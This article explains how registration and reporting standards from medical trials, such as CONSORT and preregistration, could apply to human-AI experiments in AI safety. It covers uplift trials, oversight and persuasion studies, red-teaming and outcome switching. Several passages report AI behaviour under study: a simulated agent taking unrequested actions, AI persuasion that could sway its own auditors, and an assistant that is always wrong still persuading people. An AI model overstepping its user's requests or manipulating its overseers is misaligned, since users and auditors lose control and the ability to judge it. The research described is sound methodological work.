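# Registration and Reporting Standards for Human-AI Experiments in AI Safety Research

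## The studies and the standards being compared

Registration standards specify what researchers put on public record before a study begins, and reporting standards specify what they tell readers after it ends. Most were developed for randomized trials in medicine, where an unpublished or selectively reported result can lead doctors to the wrong treatment. AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, now relies on related evidence from experiments in which people use, supervise or attack an AI system while researchers measure what they do or achieve. Developers and governments increasingly draw on these human-AI interaction experiments, which raises the question of which medical practices would make the results more believable, how much burden they would add, and which practices do not fit.

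### A randomized trial, by example

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence.

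The team split the participants into two groups, called arms. The 77 people in one arm could use the web and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the web, and firewalls blocked AI tools. This web-only arm is the control group, which shows how well similar people do without the AI models. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether a success came from the AI or from eight weeks of practice and YouTube, which both arms named as their most helpful resource.

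An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the two arms, using a program that drew on a public source of random numbers. Random assignment spreads skill, patience, prior knowledge and unmeasured differences across both arms. Apart from luck, the arms then differ only in their access to AI, which is why a randomized trial can support a causal claim.

Blinding means keeping people who could influence a result from knowing which participants are in which arm. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the people who tested their samples and analysed the data did not, because two couriers collected the samples and the team mixed those from both arms before testing them.

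Before the trial began, the team also named a primary outcome, the one measure the main conclusion would be based on. It was whether a participant grew human cells, assembled DNA and produced virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Statisticians judge whether a difference might be luck by computing a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the treatment made no difference. Hong and colleagues tested only for a benefit from AI, and their p-value was 0.759. This means that if AI access made no difference, the AI arm would still do at least this well by chance about 76% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

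A high p-value does not prove that a treatment does nothing. So few people finished in either arm that the data are consistent with a treatment success rate anywhere from a quarter of the control group's to 2.6 times it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and they describe the trial as underpowered, meaning it had too little chance of detecting an effect of realistic size.

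### Choices that can change a result

For the cell-growing task in the same trial, whether the difference between arms was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold depended on which participants the team counted. Among all 153 participants, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).

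Both counts are defensible. Counting everyone, including dropouts, estimates the effect of giving a group access to AI. Counting only regular attenders comes closer to the effect on people who persist, though those who persist with AI may differ from those who persist without it. Researcher degrees of freedom are defensible choices like this one, in design, analysis or reporting, that can change a result. They do harm even when researchers are honest. A researcher who expects an effect and can see both numbers will find good reasons to prefer one, and readers who see only that number cannot know that another existed.

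Hong and colleagues reported both counts and used the full group as their standard. After the trial had ended, they also lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of its original level. They made and disclosed this change before learning who was in which arm; otherwise, it would look alarming.

Studies of AI involve more such choices than most. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list the specification of the model, the wording of prompts and the preparation of the data, in addition to the usual decisions about analysis. Fixing these choices beforehand allows a confirmatory analysis, which tests a claim that the researchers could not have fitted to the data. An exploratory analysis looks for patterns afterwards. Hong's team, for example, pooled all the tasks in a model they built after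 the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They labelled the estimate post hoc, and it is best treated as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

### Four documents that people confuse

Trialists guard against their own flexibility by recording and dating their choices before they can see which answer each choice favours. They spread these records across several documents.

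The registry entry is a short public record. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists 24 items for it, including the sponsor, the planned number of participants and the primary outcome. Each outcome needs a name, a method of measurement and a time point. WHO's example is depression, measured by the Beck Depression Score 18 weeks after treatment ends. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) presses researchers to register. Under its *Clinical Trials* policy, journal editors should consider a paper only if the trial was registered on time. ICMJE (2026) revised the policy in January.

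A trial protocol is the full plan for running the trial, including who may join and how the team will obtain consent and record harms. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum a protocol should contain.

A protocol often only outlines the analysis, and the statistical analysis plan fills in the rest, including which participants to analyse and how to handle missing data. ICH E9, an international guideline on statistics in drug trials, defines the plan as "a more technical and detailed elaboration" of the protocol's analysis, as quoted in *Statistical analysis plans (SAPS) for academic clinical trials* (Rodriguez, Lewis and colleagues, 2013). The guideline also recommends finishing the plan before anyone breaks the blind, as *Development of guidance for statistical analysis plans (SAPs) for clinical trials* (Krishan, Stocken and colleagues, 2015) notes.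 A checklist that the medical journal JAMA published in 2017 sets out how much detail the plan needs, and *Prospective reporting of statistical analysis plans for randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) urges authors to follow it. For a simple trial, the plan can be part of the protocol.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains the checklist for the final report item by item. For example, authors should report how many people were lost from each arm and any outcome or analysis they added after the start.

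| Document | When it should be final | Governing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | At or before the first participant's consent | ICMJE policy, with WHO's 24 items |
| Protocol | Before anyone joins an arm | SPIRIT 2025, 34 items |
| Statistical analysis plan | Before the team closes the dataset for analysis | JAMA guidance of 2017 |
| Final report | After the trial | CONSORT 2025, 30 items |

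SPIRIT and CONSORT are reporting guidelines, and a paper can satisfy every item while describing a poor trial. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using CONSORT as a measure of quality. The SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extensions add items for clinical trials of AI systems.

ICMJE's rule covers only studies that test the effect of a health-related intervention on a health outcome, so it did not require Hong's team to register their trial of whether chatbots help novices grow cells. They registered it anyway on AsPredicted, a website that behavioural scientists use for preregistration, which means fixing hypotheses, methods and analyses before data collection. They filed the analysis plan there separately, after the trial had started but before unblinding, and they state that their report meets CONSORT 2025. Few other uplift studies have such a complete record to compare against.

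### The safety studies at issue

An oversight experiment tests whether a particular form of human supervision works by measuring how well people judge, correct or reject what an AI system produces. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict and confidence, and less so when they saw only the evidence it had gathered. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people to supervise a simulated AI agent,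 a system that acts on a user's behalf. The share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who wrote standing rules for the agent than among those who approved each action in turn.

Human uplift trials, such as the Cambridge laboratory trial, measure how much access to AI changes what people can do, compared with people who lack it. When the concern is misuse, the relevant comparison is with search engines and other tools that an attacker already has.

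Persuasion experiments measure how talking to an AI changes what people believe or do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments with 6,923 people and found that AI moved views on British policy 4.6 points further, on a 100-point scale, than elite competitive debaters did. This matters for safety partly because an AI system could persuade the people who audit it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) concerns both persuasion and oversight. Its participants discussed reasoning questions with an assistant. When they got no feedback on their answers, an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time.

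Red-teaming is a search for a model's weaknesses, usually with no control group. Before a release, specialists inside or outside the company try to make the model produce forbidden content, such as instructions for a weapon. A success proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs, and an unsuccessful search may mean only that the testers ran out of time or ideas. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that the exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears, without testing whether a user could do anything with it.

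These studies reach the public by different routes. Carro's team had their paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Hong, Hackenburg, Jones and Yan posted theirs as preprints, papers put online without waiting for a journal. Some persuasion research later appears in journals. Red-teaming results mostly appear in model reports, also called system cards, in which a developer describes its own safety testing. Vaccaro and colleagues find these summaries terse and nearly impossible to reproduce. Medical editors can enforce registration because authors want to publish in their journals, but a company can publish its own model report without an editor's approval.

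For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies. Nine studies were public, four were under review, and the experts did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. According to the paper, even published uplift studies often leave out important details of their methods.

### What rests on the results

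Companies have written safety frameworks that call for extra precautions when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, some of which concern uplift. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Establishing either requires an estimate of what people achieve unaided. Laws also rely on testing. Paskov and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and statutes in New York and California that require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

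Researchers disagree about whether to guard more against missing a real effect, which may help a dangerous model onto the market, or against a false alarm, which may hold back a useful one. Vaccaro and colleagues consider the missed danger worse. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and they would limit statistical corrections that could hide a risk. Kelly and colleagues set a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for any new causal claim, which makes a real danger easier to miss in a trial of fixed size. CONSORT requires authors to explain how they chose their sample size but leaves the choice to them, so it does not settle the dispute.

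Some medical trial practices fit awkwardly for more practical reasons. A drug stays the same during a trial, but participants in the Cambridge laboratory gained access to a new OpenAI model fifteen days before the end. The results appeared about six months after the trial finished, after developers had released newer models. A public protocol for a trial on biological weapons could reveal dangerous information, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes hold such plans in access-controlled repositories. A red team that had to specify every attack in advance could not follow up weaknesses it found during testing.

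## Registering a study before it begins

To register a study, a researcher fills in a form on a public website before recruiting anyone, and the site dates the entry and keeps it. Registries do not assess the study's quality. An entry becomes useful when someone later compares it with the finished paper or notices that no paper appeared.

### What the form commits a researcher to

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of medical trials, requires each study to list its purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, recruitment status, and primary and secondary outcomes (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*). Secondary outcomes are the other measures a team plans to report, which carry less weight than the primary outcome.

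Registration forms in the behavioural sciences usually cover the analysis too. *Preregistration templates as a new addition to the evidence-based toxicology toolbox*, by Mellor, Corker and Whaley, describes a template as a set of questions about the design, data collection, analysis and criteria for drawing a conclusion. Two of the three work at the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that runs one of the main registries.

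Suppose a team wants to know whether people catch more of an AI system's mistakes when they can see the evidence behind its answers. Its registration might look like this:

| Field | Possible entry | What a reader could later catch |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | People flag more errors when they see the AI's evidence | A surprise presented as a prediction |
| Sample size | 400 people, then stop | Recruiting until the p-value dips below 0.05 |
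| Exclusions | Anyone who fails both attention checks | Dropping the people who spoil the result |
| Primary outcome | Share of 20 planted errors that each person flags | A switch to speed or trust when the error count shows nothing |
| Secondary outcomes | Minutes per answer; correct answers wrongly flagged | Measures that appear in the paper from nowhere, or vanish |
| Analysis | Difference between the two arms' averages | Trying several statistical models and reporting one |

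The team can still change any of these. Registration only makes the change visible, and in a good paper the team explains where and why the study departed from the entry.

### Missing studies and convenient analyses

Studies with null results often go unpublished because researchers expect journals to reject them and so never write them up. As a result, the published record favours positive results. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics*, cite research that followed 249 social science studies and found that most of those with null results never became papers.

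A registry lets researchers identify unreported results that they would otherwise have no way to list. Hoces de la Guardia's team planned to take about 400 studies from the American Economic Association (AEA) registry, look for a reported result for every main hypothesis, and run a randomized trial of ways to recover the missing ones. Some authors would get a reminder and a blank results form. Others would get a form already filled in with any results the team had found, and a third group would get the filled-in form and up to 30 hours of a research assistant's time.

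Other results are published because researchers chose an analysis after seeing which one worked. Adjusting the analysis until the p-value is low enough to count as significant is called p-hacking. Presenting an unexpected pattern as if it had been predicted is called HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known").

Suppose an AI assistant makes no difference to how well people catch errors, and a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes. Each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team chooses one primary outcome and how to analyse it before the study begins, the risk of a false positive for its main result falls to 5%.

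### How registries spread

In 1997 the US Congress passed a law that created a registry for studies of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026).

Journal editors pushed harder for registration. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members edit several leading medical journals, announced that they would reject any trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 unless it had been registered before the first patient enrolled. Researchers could not meet this requirement by registering when they submitted the paper, because the registry shows the registration date.

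Psychology took up registration later, except in parapsychology, the study of claims of psychic ability. As Wiseman and Watt (2026) recount in *Study preregistration*, parapsychologists were reviewing study plans ahead of results long before mainstream psychologists did. The early reports reviewed this way contained fewer significant results than the field's ordinary articles. The Koestler Parapsychology Unit opened a study registry in 2012, which has received almost a hundred submissions.

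The American Economic Association (AEA) launched its registry for randomized trials in 2013. Psychologists mostly use AsPredicted, which has a short form, or the Open Science Framework (OSF), which is run by the Center for Open Science and hosts more than 100,000 public registrations. To encourage preregistration, the Center offered researchers $1,000 in 2017 and 2018 for publishing a preregistered study. It also designed a badge that journals could print on preregistered papers.

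### An entry, a plan and a Registered Report

The word "preregistered" can mean very different levels of commitment. Psychologists generally take it to include an analysis plan, but economists do not, as Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* The AEA form requires only basic information, and the plan is an optional attachment that nobody vets. Of the first 160 AEA entries that Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues inspected, 58 (36%) had a plan, and the authors had kept 35 of those plans private.

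A reader who sees "this study is registered" and a registration number learns that the study existed by a certain date, but not whether anyone had fixed the exclusions, the statistical model or even a measurable outcome.

A Registered Report is the most extensive form of registration. The researchers write the introduction and methods, and a journal has reviewers assess them before any data exist. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers carry out the study they described. Reviewers check the paper again once the results are in. The format directly addresses the problem of unpublished studies, because an editor can no longer reject a paper for finding no effect. It also lets reviewers find flaws in the plan while the team can still fix them.

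### The fall in positive heart trials

Kaplan and Irvin produced the best-known evidence that registration changes results. They collected large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year and had a cardiovascular risk factor, disease or death as its primary outcome. Researchers publish nearly all trials of that size, so few null results could be missing from the sample.

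Seventeen (57%) of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (p = 0.0005). All of the later trials had been registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones had.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If those teams had been free to choose their primary measure after seeing the data, the later success rate might have been close to the earlier one.

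Much else changed around 2000, so Kaplan and Irvin considered rival explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after), which counts against the idea that newer trials faced tougher comparisons. Nearly all the later trials had industry funding, which should have made favourable results more likely. Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which leaves less room for a new drug to help. NHLBI also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim.

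Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials in their table list a start year before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. ALLHAT, a large trial of blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs, started in 1993 and published its first results in 2000, so it cannot have been registered there before it began. Something else must have held its researchers to their primary outcome in the early years, perhaps a protocol agreed with the funder. The fall from 57% to 8% is therefore good evidence that committing to an outcome matters, but weaker evidence that a public registry is what holds researchers to that commitment.

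Brodeur and colleagues summarize two other studies of medical registration, which had different results. Fang and Humphreys compared p-values in medical journals before and after the journals began to require registration, and found no change near the significance cut-offs. Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour their sponsors.

### Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration

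*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 published Registered Reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen psychology articles that tested a hypothesis in the usual way. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

A field in which 96% of predictions come true is almost certainly leaving something out, and 44% is far easier to believe. Some of the gap may still come from what researchers choose to study. The early editorial *Registered Reports* presented the format partly as a way to address the lack of incentives to replicate other people's findings, and researchers may well choose to replicate findings they already doubt.

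Registered Reports combine a plan with early peer review and guaranteed publication, so their results do not show what a plan achieves alone. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) therefore excluded them from *Preregistration in practice*. They took 193 psychology studies that had won the Center's prize or a preregistration badge, and paired each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited some of the same work.

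The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered group (an average correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.175). Preregistered studies did not contain significantly fewer statistical errors either.

Researchers had carried out a power analysis in 55% of the registered studies, compared with 23% of the unregistered ones. A power analysis calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. The registered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. Registration may prompt researchers to do a power analysis, or careful researchers may be more likely to register their studies.

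Earlier comparisons had been more favorable to preregistration. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a median correlation of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in other studies. Results were positive in 64% of the preregistered studies and 79% of the others. Registered Reports made up only a small part of the preregistered sample and do not explain the gap, since the other preregistered studies had similarly small effects. But Schäfer and Schwarz sampled the two groups separately, so the groups may also differ in topic.

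Van den Akker and colleagues discuss a weakness in their null finding. They counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but nearly everything in the results sections of the unregistered ones, where hypotheses were harder to identify. Minor results are less often positive than a paper's main result, so this could have lowered the share of positive results in the unregistered studies and hidden a real difference.

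Summaries of this literature are often more favorable to preregistration than the studies they cite. Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, citing van den Akker's group among others, but that group's paper, *Preregistration in practice*, found no reliable difference in either. Mellor and colleagues write that preregistration "seems to work" and cite the paper by Scheel and colleagues. Every registered study in that paper had also been peer reviewed and accepted in advance, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preregistration.

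### Sixteen thousand test statistics

Economists treat the analysis plan as optional, so preregistered studies with a plan can be compared to those without one, which is not easily done in psychology. Brodeur and colleagues gathered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 counted as preregistered, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without.

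They then looked for signs of p-hacking. A z-statistic is a result divided by its standard error, and a value of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05. Without p-hacking, the distribution of results should be smooth around that point. If researchers adjust their analyses until they reach significance, too many results fall just above 1.96 and too few just below. Among results close to 1.96, the share above it was only two percentage points lower in preregistered studies than in unregistered ones, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.449).

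Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how many times more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one. A ratio of 1 would mean no bias.

| Trials | Articles | Significant results favoured by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Preregistered, all | 83 | 1.65 |
| Preregistered, no analysis plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Preregistered, with analysis plan | 44 | 1.38 |

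Registration alone made no visible difference, but registered trials with a plan looked better than those without one. The share of results just over the 0.05 threshold was also about ten percentage points lower in trials with a plan.

Brodeur and colleagues' comparison of registered trials with and without plans does not establish that plans work. They had not planned the comparison and label it exploratory, and the groups are small. When they compared trials that had a plan with trials that had never been registered, the difference near the 0.05 significance threshold disappeared, so the unusual group may be the trials registered without a plan. They raise the possibility that some researchers register minimally to gain the credential without the constraint, and they warn that the apparent benefit of plans might not persist if journals made plans compulsory.

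Vague entries are part of the problem. Some registrations gave the primary outcome as "health outcomes", which almost any medical result would satisfy, rather than a specific outcome such as "incidence of cardiac arrest". About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Vague entries matched the published outcomes slightly more often than specific ones did (74% against 68%), since a loose description is easier to match. A journal that checked only for agreement would therefore favor authors who registered vague outcomes. However, the analysis did not show that specific entries reduced p-hacking (p = 0.268), so the case for precision rests more on logic than on data.

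Some trials are registered late. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended. When they required registration before the start, only 29 articles qualified. How much late registration matters depends on what the researchers had seen by then. A plan written halfway through a trial keeps most of its value if nobody analysing the data knows who is in which arm, as was the case when Hong's team filed theirs, but it keeps almost none if the team has already looked at the results by arm. Readers cannot tell from the date alone which of these happened. Brodeur and colleagues posted their own plan after collecting the test statistics but before coding which trials had registered. Because they could not prove that they had done no analysis before posting it, they asked readers to treat the whole study as exploratory.

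### When nobody compares the plan with the paper

For a while there seemed to be direct evidence that preregistration and related practices make findings more replicable. Protzko and colleagues, who included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86% of effects replicated in a project on 16 new findings from laboratories that had preregistered their studies and followed other recommended practices. The survey article *Registered report: Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration* cited the figure as a sign that such practices can drastically raise replication rates.

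The journal retracted the article in 2024. According to the retraction notice, the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the title's claim, although the article said they had, and they had selected outcomes with knowledge of the data. *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, reports that the original plan was to test the "decline effect", the idea that findings shrink merely because scientists study them. The test found no such effect, and the article put most of it in the supplement and presented the project as a study of replicability.

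In the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper during the journal's investigation, writes that the paper also claimed its pilot studies were preregistered. She searched the project's files and found preregistrations for only a handful of the pilots. Two reviewers had complained before publication that details about the pilots were missing.

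The retraction leaves open whether these practices raise replication rates. It does show that a paper can misdescribe its own registration and still pass peer review at a prominent journal, even when it is written by leading experts on the rules. Outsiders eventually found the problem, but only after spending months reading the public record.

Smaller departures are routine. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the 27 preregistered studies that had earned a badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Two followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. Many deviations were probably sensible, because recruitment falls short and measures fail. But readers who trusted the badge would not have known about undisclosed deviations, and could not have judged which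 ones favored the reported result.

### Room for discovery

Critics worry that preregistration makes researchers too cautious. Some of the best findings are accidents, and a scientist who has promised to run one analysis may feel unable to follow up something odd in the data.

Mellor and colleagues answer that scientists generate new hypotheses through unplanned research, and that the harm comes from presenting it as a test. Brodeur and colleagues likewise want journals to keep publishing unregistered analyses, with a label. This seems right, but the label can hurt a paper if editors and reviewers take "exploratory" to mean worthless, and no registry can fix that. The fear that preregistered papers are harder to publish is less justified. van den Akker and colleagues found that journals took about as long to review them as other papers (258 days on average against 269), and that they collected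 slightly more citations.

A plan also takes time to write, because even a simple trial involves many decisions about data handling. Brodeur and colleagues expect the burden to fall hardest on junior researchers and those without assistants. Some of the work would otherwise be done at the end of the project, but some is wasted because the plan covers situations that never arise.

Jessica's more basic complaint is that people oversell these practices as a recipe for good research, when registration cannot fix a design that is unable to answer the study's question. An oversight experiment with implausible tasks would remain uninformative however detailed its registration.

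### Registration in human-AI experiments

Preregistration is easy to find in research on AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues describe all four of their 2026 experiments as preregistered, and they separately preregistered the online tournament that supplied some of their human persuaders. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier preregistered experiment with 4,955 people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a preregistered study of how voters judge campaigns that use AI to contact them, with 1,800 participants in the United States and Britain. All three papers deal with political communication, where researchers have adopted practices from the wider social sciences.

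Examples like these can't establish how common preregistration is, because abstracts tend to mention it when a study was preregistered and omit the subject otherwise. Measuring the rate would require checking every paper in a defined set, as Brodeur and colleagues did for economics, where the preregistered share of trials rose from under 15% in 2018 to 40% in 2021. Machine learning appears to be at an earlier stage. Vaccaro finds that disclosure norms are underdeveloped for behavioural experiments that use AI agents in place of human participants, and urges conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard.

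Uplift trials may benefit most from registration, even if the entry is bare. Three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues covered will probably never be published. If so, outsiders will not learn whether those studies found that a model helps people do something dangerous, and without a registry they may not learn that the studies took place. An entry with only a title, a date and a sample size would expose very little sensitive detail and would let a regulator ask what happened.

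For oversight and persuasion experiments, where publication is the norm, a bare registry entry adds much less, so the contents of the plan matter more. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the finding that AI persuades better than human experts is the obvious candidate for a primary outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues also conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster, partly because coached experts could tie with an AI restricted to human speed and message length. Researchers often form explanations like this after seeing the first results. This one deserves more confidence if they predicted the tie when registering the restricted-AI comparison than if they interpreted it afterwards.

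Studies involving an AI also have a loophole that medicine lacks. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, which limits how many versions of an experiment a team can try, but trying another prompt costs pennies. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a simulated study of anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, varying the model, the prompt and other details. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A team could tune an AI assistant through dozens of prompts, register the one that worked best, and then run a flawless confirmatory trial on human participants. The trial would be a fair test of that assistant, but readers would overestimate what the model does in ordinary use unless the team also registered how many prompts it had tried before that one.

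## Switched outcomes and unplanned analyses

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the ones a team planned, or changing which are primary and which are secondary, without telling the reader. A registry entry makes a switch detectable, but only if someone compares the entry with the finished paper, and few people do. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of medical journal reviewers in which only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry information in the previous two years.

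### What counts as a switch

Take again the team that wants to know whether people catch more of an AI system's mistakes when they can see the evidence behind its answers. Suppose its registered primary outcome is the share of 20 planted errors that each person flags on the day of training. The team could switch that outcome in several ways:

| Kind of switch | What the paper would contain |
|---|---|
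| Dropping | Nothing about the planted errors |
| Adding | A rating of trust in the AI that the plan never mentioned |
| Promoting and demoting | Speed as the main result, with the error count among the minor ones |
| Redefining | The share of people who flagged at least half of the errors |
| Moving the time point | Errors flagged a week after training |

*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, lists most of these forms. Redefinition is the easiest to miss because the paper still appears to report the planned outcome.

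Any of these changes might be sensible. If nearly everyone flags all 20 errors on the first day, the planned measure can't separate the two groups, but a harder test a week later might. CONSORT therefore allows changes and asks authors to report "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". The *CONSORT 2010 Statement* introduced this item, citing evidence that authors frequently present unplanned outcomes while ignoring the planned ones. A declared change is not outcome switching, even if the reader thinks it was a bad idea.

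Readers also need to know what the team had seen when it made the change. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement*, which covers trials that adjust their design along the way, recommends that authors state whether any unplanned change came after they had access to key trial information. Replacing a measure because pilot participants found it too easy is harmless, but replacing it because the two arms showed no difference can produce a false finding.

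### Ten outcomes and no real effect

Suppose showing people the evidence has no effect, and the team tests 10 independent outcomes at the 0.05 threshold instead of the 20 in the earlier calculation. The chance of at least one false positive is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

If the team then reports only the statistically significant outcome, with, say, p = 0.03, readers can't tell it apart from a single planned test with the same p-value. But this practice produces a false positive in 40% of studies where there is no effect.

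Real outcomes are rarely independent. People who flag more errors probably also take more time and express less trust, and when measures are correlated, the chance of at least one false positive usually falls between 5% and 40%. Declaring the other nine outcomes does not change that chance, but it lets readers discount the result because they know ten outcomes were tested.

Evidence from medicine suggests that switches tend to favour positive findings. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2015) reviewed 27 studies that had compared trial plans with published papers. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight studies that also examined the effect on statistical significance, the switch favoured a significant result in half of the trials. The literature review mentioned above cites a 2024 study that found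 a similar pattern in stroke trials, where those with negative findings tended to omit planned outcomes and those with positive findings tended to add new ones.

### How COMPare checked 67 trials

Most research on outcome switching counts discrepancies years later and names no individual papers. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine Outcome Monitoring Project (COMPare), based at the University of Oxford, tried to correct each paper as it came out. As Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, describe it, the team took every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals, all of them listed as endorsing CONSORT. For each trial it worked through the same steps:

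1. One researcher collected the article, its appendices, the registry entry and the protocol.
2. The researcher looked for the outcomes as they stood before the trial began. A protocol from before the start took priority, or a later one with a log of changes. If neither was public, the researcher used the last registry version from before the start, which registries keep in an archive.
3. The researcher searched the article and appendices for each planned outcome, and recorded whether it appeared and at what rank. Any outcome that was in the article but not in the plan went on a second list, with a note of whether the authors had declared it as new.
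4. A second researcher checked this work. A senior academic then repeated the extraction in full.
5. If any undeclared discrepancy remained, the team sent the journal a short, standardized letter describing it.

The team matched outcomes even when their wording differed, and counted a change as correct reporting if the paper declared it. Checking one trial took between one and seven hours. The team posted its coding sheets online so that authors and editors could contest any entry.

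Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter. The articles correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also included 365 undeclared additional outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial.

| Journal | Trials | Trials needing a letter | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 22 | 20 | 96% | 0 |
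| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 71% | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 82% | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 44% | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 25% | 2 |
| All five | 67 | 58 | 76% | 23 |

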